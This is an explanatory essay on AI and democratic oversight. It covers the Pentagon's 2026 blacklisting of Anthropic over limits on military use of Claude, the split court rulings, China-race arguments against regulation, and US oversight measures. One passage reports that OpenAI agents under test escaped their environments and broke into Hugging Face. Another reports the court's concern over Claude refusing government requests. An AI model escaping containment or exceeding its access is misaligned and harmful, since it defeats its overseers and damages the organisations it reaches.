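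A few public bodies have begun to leave American technology suppliers. The International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative after Washington sanctioned the court's officials. In January 2026 France announced that its civil servants would stop using Teams and Zoom by 2027. These customers feared that an American president could cut off their access, a concern about unchecked power as much as about foreign policy. They are still a very small part of a market that American companies dominate.

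Some countries have also moved closer to China. In January 2026 Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, and China agreed to cut its tariffs on Canadian farm products. Canada's reasons were mainly commercial, since Trump had imposed tariffs on its exports, but he had also talked of annexing it. Only 35 percent of Canadians now call the United States a reliable partner, down from 83 percent in 2022.

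In February 2025 the United States broke with most of its NATO allies at the United Nations, voting with Russia and North Korea against a resolution on Ukraine that those allies supported. Nord and colleagues contrasted this with the solid alliance that had backed Ukraine three years earlier. The break came from a change in American policy towards Russia, which a fully accountable government could also have made.

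### Partner or model?

Huang (2026), in *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability*, interprets China's lead as more a loss of American soft power than a Chinese surge. In the 20 countries that Pew surveys every year, the United States went from 26 points ahead of China to ten points behind. The American decline accounts for 22 points of that 36-point change, and China's rise accounts for the other 14.

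Much of the favorable opinion of China seems to be goodwill towards a partner. In 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75 percent thought the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, compared with 45 percent for China. In South Africa, 72 percent called China reliable, while 46 percent said the same of the United States. People can hold these opinions without wanting a one-party state, and Pew did not ask whether respondents wanted one. They may also know little about how China is ruled. Walker (2023), in *The World Has Become Flatter for Authoritarian Regimes*, argues that many societies dealing with China understand its system only superficially, partly because of Chinese propaganda.

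A political model's appeal is better measured by whether other governments copy it than by opinion surveys, and so far there is little sign of copying. V-Dem counted 45 countries moving towards autocracy in 2024 and 44 in 2025, so the American decline did not set off an immediate wave. Most of those governments still hold elections while weakening the press and the courts, which resembles Hungary under Viktor Orbán more than China under Xi Jinping. If the United States is losing an ideological contest, elected strongmen of this kind may be the ones who benefit, and surveys comparing the United States with China cannot detect that.

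## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who may limit military AI

In 2026 a version of the argument against imitation was at issue in a dispute over the terms of a military contract. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to let the US armed forces use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. The Trump administration then declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the administration acted lawfully.

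### Amodei's rule

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had set out his views on military AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei argues that AI could remove this limit. He lists four uses that worry him most. Swarms of armed drones could defeat an army or follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. An AI companion could use years of knowledge about a person to feed them propaganda. AI could also advise a ruler on strategy, as a "virtual Bismarck".

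Amodei still wants democracies to have powerful military AI, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies that have it. He thinks they should use it for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. A democracy, in his view, should never direct mass surveillance or mass propaganda at its own people. He does not rule out autonomous weapons or AI strategic advice, since both could help defend a democracy under attack, but he wants safeguards so that a handful of people cannot command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

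Anthropic's contract terms therefore follow only partly from the essay. The ban on surveillance was mostly a matter of principle, but the ban on autonomous weapons rested largely on the company's judgement that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and better technology could change that judgement.

### From contract term to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The military's terms had always included both restrictions, and the Pentagon had not treated them as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary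 Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's new name for the defence secretary), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to it.

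Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

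On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two laws. He relied on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, an under-secretary, described Anthropic as hostile. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who temporarily blocked the measures before her that month. She found "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as reported in Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and confirmed that ruling in a final judgment on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in its case.

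| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Measures under review | The designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain |
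| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A hearing afterwards was enough |

Lin found almost no evidence of danger. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but nobody disputed the company's evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining claim was that officials could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticised them in the press. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. But the law gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and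 the Constitution did not let him punish the company for its opinions.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, relied on a broader law. They held that Anthropic could "manipulate" Claude, in the ordinary sense of the word, by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. Claude had refused requests from government users more than once, and a dispute over one overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Anthropic could not access installed models, but the risk remained because the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic shapes each one.

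They also said the Pentagon did not have to choose a milder measure, because ending its own contract with Anthropic would not have removed Claude from systems that other contractors had built. Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every major contractor's uses of Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the ruling.

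The majority's examples were less alarming than they sound. In one, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The overseas operation was apparently the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in it, but before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

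Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. On her reading, the law did not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She added that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described a different kind of threat.

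Henderson identifies a real problem with the majority's reading. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so on that reading almost any of them could qualify as a supply chain risk. The law requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the court accepted these findings in Anthropic's case even though the record showed little sign that officials had considered anything milder. The majority's reading does fit the words "any person", which Congress chose for the 2018 law after using "an adversary" in the earlier law.

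The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and she was judging much harsher measures. Excluding a product from military systems may be ordinary caution, but a ban on unrelated business looks more like punishment. The courts disagree about why Hegseth acted, although both had access to the same statements and emails.

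For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors run, while the wider bans remain blocked. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court had announced no decision by early December.

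### A company's veto or a government's revenge

The government has a serious democratic argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a general, but the public has no control over Anthropic. If the company can forbid a lawful operation, it makes military policy without answering to anyone the policy affects. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could phone them to ask for an exception in an emergency. An officer under attack could hardly wait for the company to decide. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit as calling it a "deeply sobering prospect" that an over-restricted model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

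One can accept this argument without thinking Anthropic disloyal. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief for the government in Washington. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the institute's view that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. Amodei's essay partly supports this view, since it lists AI companies among the groups that might misuse AI to gain power.

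But Anthropic's veto was weaker than officials implied. On the military version of Claude, the two bans were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the bans. Amodei had also offered repeatedly to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The argument about vetoes therefore justifies refusing to buy Claude, and perhaps removing it from contractors' military systems, but not barring a company that makes uniforms from using Claude for its accounts.

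Anthropic's supporters argue that a government that tries to ruin a company for publicly refusing it is doing what its rivals do. China's treatment of Jack Ma after he criticised its financial regulators is a close comparison. Both governments had a legitimate concern about a powerful private firm, and both acted just after the firm's leader had embarrassed them. If Lin is right about the motive, Hegseth's order was an attempt to silence a critic by punishing it. Together with the administration's pressure on law firms, broadcasters and universities, it would be part of an authoritarian practice in Glasius's sense. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the exclusion it upheld was a practical decision about what to buy.

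The comparison with China also has limits. Unlike Ma, who fell silent and whom no court could have helped, Amodei kept giving interviews, and a judge struck down the broadest measures against his company. Those who filed briefs for Anthropic included former military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. Liberal institutions limited the damage, although the case took almost six months to reach Lin's final judgment.

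### What "lawful" permits

The Pentagon denied wanting either of the uses that Anthropic refused, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, a promise to use Claude only lawfully should protect them, and Anthropic's refusal was unnecessary. Anthropic replied that the law permits more than most people suppose. Amodei told Michael that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

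Purchased data is the clearest example. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches, but in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people generally lose that protection for records they share with a business, such as a bank. In 2018, the Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States*, requiring police to get a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company.

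The *Carpenter* ruling concerned records that the government had forced a company to hand over. Phone apps and advertisers also collect location data, and data brokers sell it to anyone who pays. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought such data and did not think *Carpenter* required it to get a warrant. A 1986 law stops phone and internet companies from giving customer records directly to the government without legal process, but it generally does not cover brokers. An agency may therefore be able to buy information that it would need a judge's permission to demand.

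For years the amount of data limited what agencies could do with it. An analyst who spent one minute on each of 300 million people would need about 2,500 working years. A language model could read the same records far faster, connect a person's movements with their purchases and browsing, and guess who attends a mosque, a gun show or a protest. Each purchase of data might be lawful, but the result would still be close to what most people mean by mass surveillance. Amodei's essay gives another example, in which the government records every conversation in public places and uses AI to work out citizens' loyalties. He thinks the Constitution would probably allow this.

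Congress could end much of this uncertainty. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to stop intelligence and police agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on the bill. A law would also answer the government's complaint that an unelected company was setting the limits. Amodei favours legislation, and perhaps a constitutional amendment. In the meantime, the only rule against such uses of Claude was a contract term written by a company, which a new supplier or a change of management could remove.

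### What other companies accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had just agreed to let the military use its model for classified work under the "all lawful uses" standard. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's order against Anthropic.

OpenAI accepted the disputed wording but added limits. Under the published parts of its contract, the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. These limits relied largely on existing law, so at first they did little to restrict the use of purchased data. After a few days of public criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment prohibiting deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. OpenAI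 also planned to run its own safety checks on the models. Amodei called these checks "safety theater" in an internal message that later leaked.

Amodei was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, and the public has not seen the whole contract. But the amendment weakens the claim that the military cannot tolerate any limit from a supplier, because the Pentagon apparently accepted one on a subject it had disputed with Anthropic. The difference may be who has the final say. OpenAI's terms tie most of its limits to the law and official policy, which the government interprets and can partly change, whereas Anthropic wanted two bans that would hold whatever the law allowed.

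### Did the exclusion weaken the military?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what the military lost by removing Claude. Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities", and the government gave the armed forces about six months to replace it, which suggests the change was neither trivial nor urgent. Other suppliers were available, and any difference in quality would show mainly in classified work.

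Officials outside the Pentagon acted as if they still wanted Anthropic's help. In April the company gave several agencies access to Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. This is some evidence that a complete ban would have hurt the government. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the company might sabotage its own products, but consistent with the D.C. Circuit's narrower worry that a model might refuse an order in battle.

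The financial cost to Anthropic is uncertain too. The company claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but it had reason to emphasise the harm in court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit in April considered that loss a "relatively contained risk" to one company, compared with having judges manage military technology during the war with Iran.

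The effect on other suppliers could matter more. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, and other former security officials urged the full court to rehear the case, claiming that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). These are predictions by Anthropic's allies, and so far companies such as OpenAI have kept signing contracts.

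A company that wants to keep its military business could also respond by staying quiet. Anthropic's message to the Pentagon included a technical warning that its product was not reliable enough to choose targets alone. Russian officers learned not to report bad news to their superiors, and the army discovered its weaknesses in battle. If American suppliers conclude that they could lose their other customers as well by giving such a warning, some may agree to "all lawful uses" and leave the military to discover the faults itself.

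## The race with China as an argument for less oversight

Anthropic refused to give the American government unlimited use of its AI, but it agreed that the United States must stay ahead of China. Nearly everyone with influence over American AI policy says something similar. Critics suspect that people often say "democracies must lead" to justify things they want for other reasons, such as looser rules or government contracts. If the critics are right, these people are using praise for free institutions as an excuse to weaken oversight, meaning the power of legislatures, courts, regulators, auditors and the public to inspect, limit and correct those who build or use a technology.

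### From sales pitch to national policy

In July 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

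In 2018 the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, after a political consultancy obtained data on millions of the site's users. He warned that if Congress restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese ones.

Fear of China has also led to more government control. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, and the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips the next year. But lobbyists for American AI companies have usually cited China as a reason to reject proposed rules that would bind those companies. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Opponents warned on a website funded by the investment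 firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it. The main reason he gave was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used.

The argument became official policy in 2025. That January, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) told the incoming Trump administration that it could establish a historic advantage for the free world. (Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.) In March, OpenAI sent the White House policy proposals that mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every request, including looser copyright limits on training data. At a House hearing in June, a member of Congress said, "We are in a new Cold War" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, testified there that AI built in democracies would be better for all of humanity. The administration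 opened its AI Action Plan, published in July, by declaring a race for global dominance. It called for fewer regulations and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to fund it.

State laws were the main target because Congress had passed few AI laws. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump tried again by executive order, arguing that American companies could win the race only if they were free from cumbersome regulation. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

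Some arguments against state AI laws don't depend on China. Thierer, a policy analyst, told a House committee that existing laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security already apply to AI. A company may also reasonably prefer one set of rules to fifty. Yet the committee called its hearing "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership", which presented AI regulation as a question of national leadership.

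Some companies and their allies use the race to question their critics' loyalty. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders discussed international cooperation on AI with two Chinese scientists. The head of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, said lawmakers like Sanders were walking right into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* describes similar attacks on critics by the director of Build American AI. That group is backed by Leading the Future, a political fund to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million. In the 1950s, southern politicians similarly dismissed racial integration as a communist plot.

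### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a technological race before. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and a month later a committee of outside experts secretly warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The findings leaked. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Politicians called the expected American shortfall the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

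The missile gap favoured the United States. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, while the United States had several dozen.

Such an error can arise without anyone lying. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and Soviet secrecy kept outsiders from checking. The highest estimates came from the US Air Force, which would operate any new American missiles. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he kept the flights secret and so could not show voters his evidence.

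The truth about the missile gap came out too late to change policy much. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, but the White House disowned the remark. The administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 the administration revealed how far ahead the United States was, and a year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to catch up. The scare also did some good, since it led Congress to pay for science teaching and student loans.

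The AI race differs in one important respect. Anyone can test many of China's best models, and they really are only months behind. If Americans are exaggerating this time, it is probably about China's intentions. Transformer points out that AI+, China's main plan for the technology, does not mention AGI and concentrates on putting AI to work in industry. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state racing for AGI would need to do. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion. (Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic, which the article discloses, but it criticises Amodei along with his competitors.)

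Published plans are weak evidence of what a government, especially a secretive one, will do. Even if China is not seeking AGI, it could benefit from a model that finds weaknesses in foreign computer systems. Still, American officials who assume that China is racing for AGI may provoke the race they fear, as the Minuteman programme helped provoke a Soviet build-up.

### The critics' arguments

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, Current Affairs' response to Amodei's January 2026 essay, objects that a government's treatment of its own people is a poor guide to whether it will attack others. It considers the United States far more aggressive than China in this century. It also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations look threatening to another, so both arm and neither becomes safer.

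The distinction between repression and aggression is sound, but the magazine goes too far when it calls China the more trustworthy country. China refuses to rule out taking Taiwan by force, and its companies sell surveillance technology to other repressive governments. Better tools of repression would also harm more than a billion people in China, even if no other country suffered.

Another difficulty is that few people who want to "lead" explain what that means. Bauschard (2026) notes in *The Race to What?* that one country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers. A higher test score matters to security only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. McDonald and Burrows argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that the ability to use AI widely matters far more than having the most powerful model. A large lead could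 also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI before the advantage became permanent.

The people who warn about China tend to profit from the policies they recommend. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, whose models compete with Chinese ones, wants to keep advanced chips out of China. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, accuses Anthropic of using export controls to justify wider regulation that would protect its market position. Chip controls may be wise even if they help Anthropic, but a financial interest is a good reason to want independent evidence, as it was when the Air Force counted Soviet missiles.

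Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that sincerity is not enough. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, as supervisors do in some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

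This is the most important objection because it would hold even if China were aggressive, the lead were well defined and nobody stood to profit. A free country does not normally rely on the good character of powerful people. Parliament, for example, took away William III's power to default on his debts instead of asking him to promise that he would repay them.

### Rice's argument from exposure

Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, defends the race with China and light regulation. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of emerging technologies*, she accepts that new technologies will bring mistakes and says she would rather they happened in a democracy, where "we will have congressional hearings" and investigative reporting. She says China would hide its mistakes and lie about them, as it did with COVID. This is one of her reasons for preferring a "light touch" on regulation.

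The events of 2026 partly support her. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, published an investigation, and OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Chinese companies disclose less. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025.

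But Rice's argument is a better reason for a democracy to develop AI than to regulate it lightly. Congress cannot hold a hearing about an accident a company has kept secret, so exposure works best when the law requires companies to report accidents. Exposure can also take a long time. The CIA opened Americans' letters for about twenty years before the public found out. And nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, even if newspapers report the danger.

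### Anthropic's case for a lead

*2028*, which Anthropic published in May, gives the fullest version of the argument that democracies must lead. One reason is Amodei's warning that dictators with powerful AI would no longer need people to enforce their orders. Another is that whoever gets a powerful model first can use it before others have one. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

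The paper defines a lead more specifically than most, dividing the competition into the quality of models, their use at home, their sale abroad, and political stability during economic change. According to the paper, the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in model quality by 2028. It argues that China depends on foreign chips, and one analysis projects that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

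Anthropic also reverses the usual race argument, claiming that a large lead over China allows companies and governments to be cautious. If China is close behind, it argues, companies will rush out models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. That may be true, but a government can always use this argument to put off regulation until the lead is larger.

The paper's recommendations are more revealing than its reasons. It proposes tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against Chinese companies that copy American models, and government help to sell American AI abroad. American chipmakers might lose sales, but none of these measures would restrict an American AI developer. The paper also leaves the rules for AI to "democratically elected governments" and proposes no limits on how those governments may use AI at home. Anthropic had fought the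 Pentagon over such limits less than three months earlier.

### Amodei's calls for limits

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed much of what the May paper left out. Independent testers would have to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft, but the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

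He also wanted Congress to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk. He thought anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have AI as capable as the government's. He worried that it was unsafe to entrust such a powerful technology entirely to either governments or companies.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress. Amodei argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could make it improve faster than people could learn to control it, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what badly controlled agents might do. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part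 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, make the evaluators compulsory, and set speed limits on AI that improves itself.

These proposals answer part of Karpf's criticism, since Amodei now wants the government to enforce checks that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. But Karpf also complains that Amodei favours rules that help Anthropic, and compulsory tests do cost a company less if it already runs them.

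Opponents soon used the race argument against Amodei. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, approvingly cited a series of Trump's posts about the importance of winning. Amodei and Pottinger had made much the same case to Trump 20 months earlier.

### Slowing by the size of the lead

Amodei's September plan, as Bauschard reports it, allows democracies to slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, because slowing by more could let Chinese projects pull ahead. This limit is less precise than it sounds, because it depends heavily on how one measures the lead and on how fast each side is moving.

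Suppose American companies are six months ahead, the low end of the range that the writer Dan Wang gives in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Let China's speed be 1, meaning it makes one month's progress each month.

| American speed | Change in the lead each month | How long a six-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a complete stop) | Shrinks by 1 month | 6 months |
| 0.5 | Shrinks by half a month | 12 months |
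| 1 | None | Indefinitely |
| 1.9 | Grows by 0.9 months | It keeps growing |

The last row uses an estimate from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which may let it do research about 1.9 times as fast. If so, American companies could slow to China's speed without losing their lead. At that speed, a year's work would take them nearly 23 months, leaving almost 11 extra months for safety, more than the six-month lead seems to allow.

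If this calculation were right and American companies were moving 1.9 times as fast, their lead would grow by nearly 11 months a year, but the measured lead has not grown at anything like that rate. One explanation is that Chinese companies advance partly by learning from American models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

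In a second example, both countries start at speed 1, but half of China's progress comes from American advances. If American companies halve their speed, China's falls to 0.75. The lead shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month, so it lasts 24 months instead of 12. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because China could keep copying existing American models for a while, even if new ones arrived more slowly.

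The result also depends on who measures the lead. At half speed, and without this copying effect, a three-month lead would last six months and a nine-month lead would last 18. Credible estimates of the lead span that range, so a company that did not want to slow down could choose a low one. The condition also allows the least caution when the two sides are level, which is when Anthropic expects companies to take the most risks. China could never slow down under the same rule, because it has no lead. An agreement between the two countries therefore matters more than its place as the last of Amodei's three steps suggests.

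Slowing down may do less harm than any of these figures imply. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A lead is also of little use if spies can steal the model, and better security takes time. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argued in November that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China by other means, such as export controls.

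### American oversight in December 2026

Trump changed course in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the framework a good basis for regulation but regretted that Trump had not made it compulsory. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about what companies would gain from taking part.

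The government soon showed that it could also compel AI companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of one of its own models at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any intent to create one. By October the government had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Officials were still withholding the details in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

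On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), which is also voluntary. In December, the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

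| Measure | Can it bind a company? | Who can check how officials or companies use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release framework | Not formally | Few people outside the government and the companies |
| Export controls | Yes | Congress, and courts to a very limited extent |
| September accord | No | Outside auditors, whom the companies hire |
| State laws, such as California's SB 53 | Yes | State officials, courts and, through published safety documents, the public |
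| Lawsuits over harm | Yes, usually afterwards | Courts |

The United States does regulate AI companies. The executive order and the export controls give officials considerable power over them, but these officials answer to hardly anyone for how they use it. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding both the normal rulemaking process and judicial review. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a company has little chance of overturning one.

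The lack of a published standard matters especially in Anthropic's case, because the administration had already tried to blacklist the company in February. The administration may have had a sound security reason for withdrawing the models in June, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it would have treated a friendlier company the same way. China's technology companies faced the same uncertainty during the crackdown that began in 2020.

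Executive discretion lets the government control companies, but it counts as oversight only if someone else can check the officials. Some secrecy is reasonable because a full account of the tests might help hackers, but by Glasius's standard the procedure for keeping information secret should be public. The government could publish its criteria, give a blocked company written reasons and a prompt appeal, and show the classified details to a congressional committee. Until it does, the framework remains close to an authoritarian practice, even if officials use it for good ends.

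The companies were disappointed too. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry had counted on Trump's hands-off approach, but by late June some in the industry wanted the kind of regulation Biden had favoured. Many companies had resisted predictable rules on the grounds that they would help China, but such rules would have protected the companies from sudden orders.

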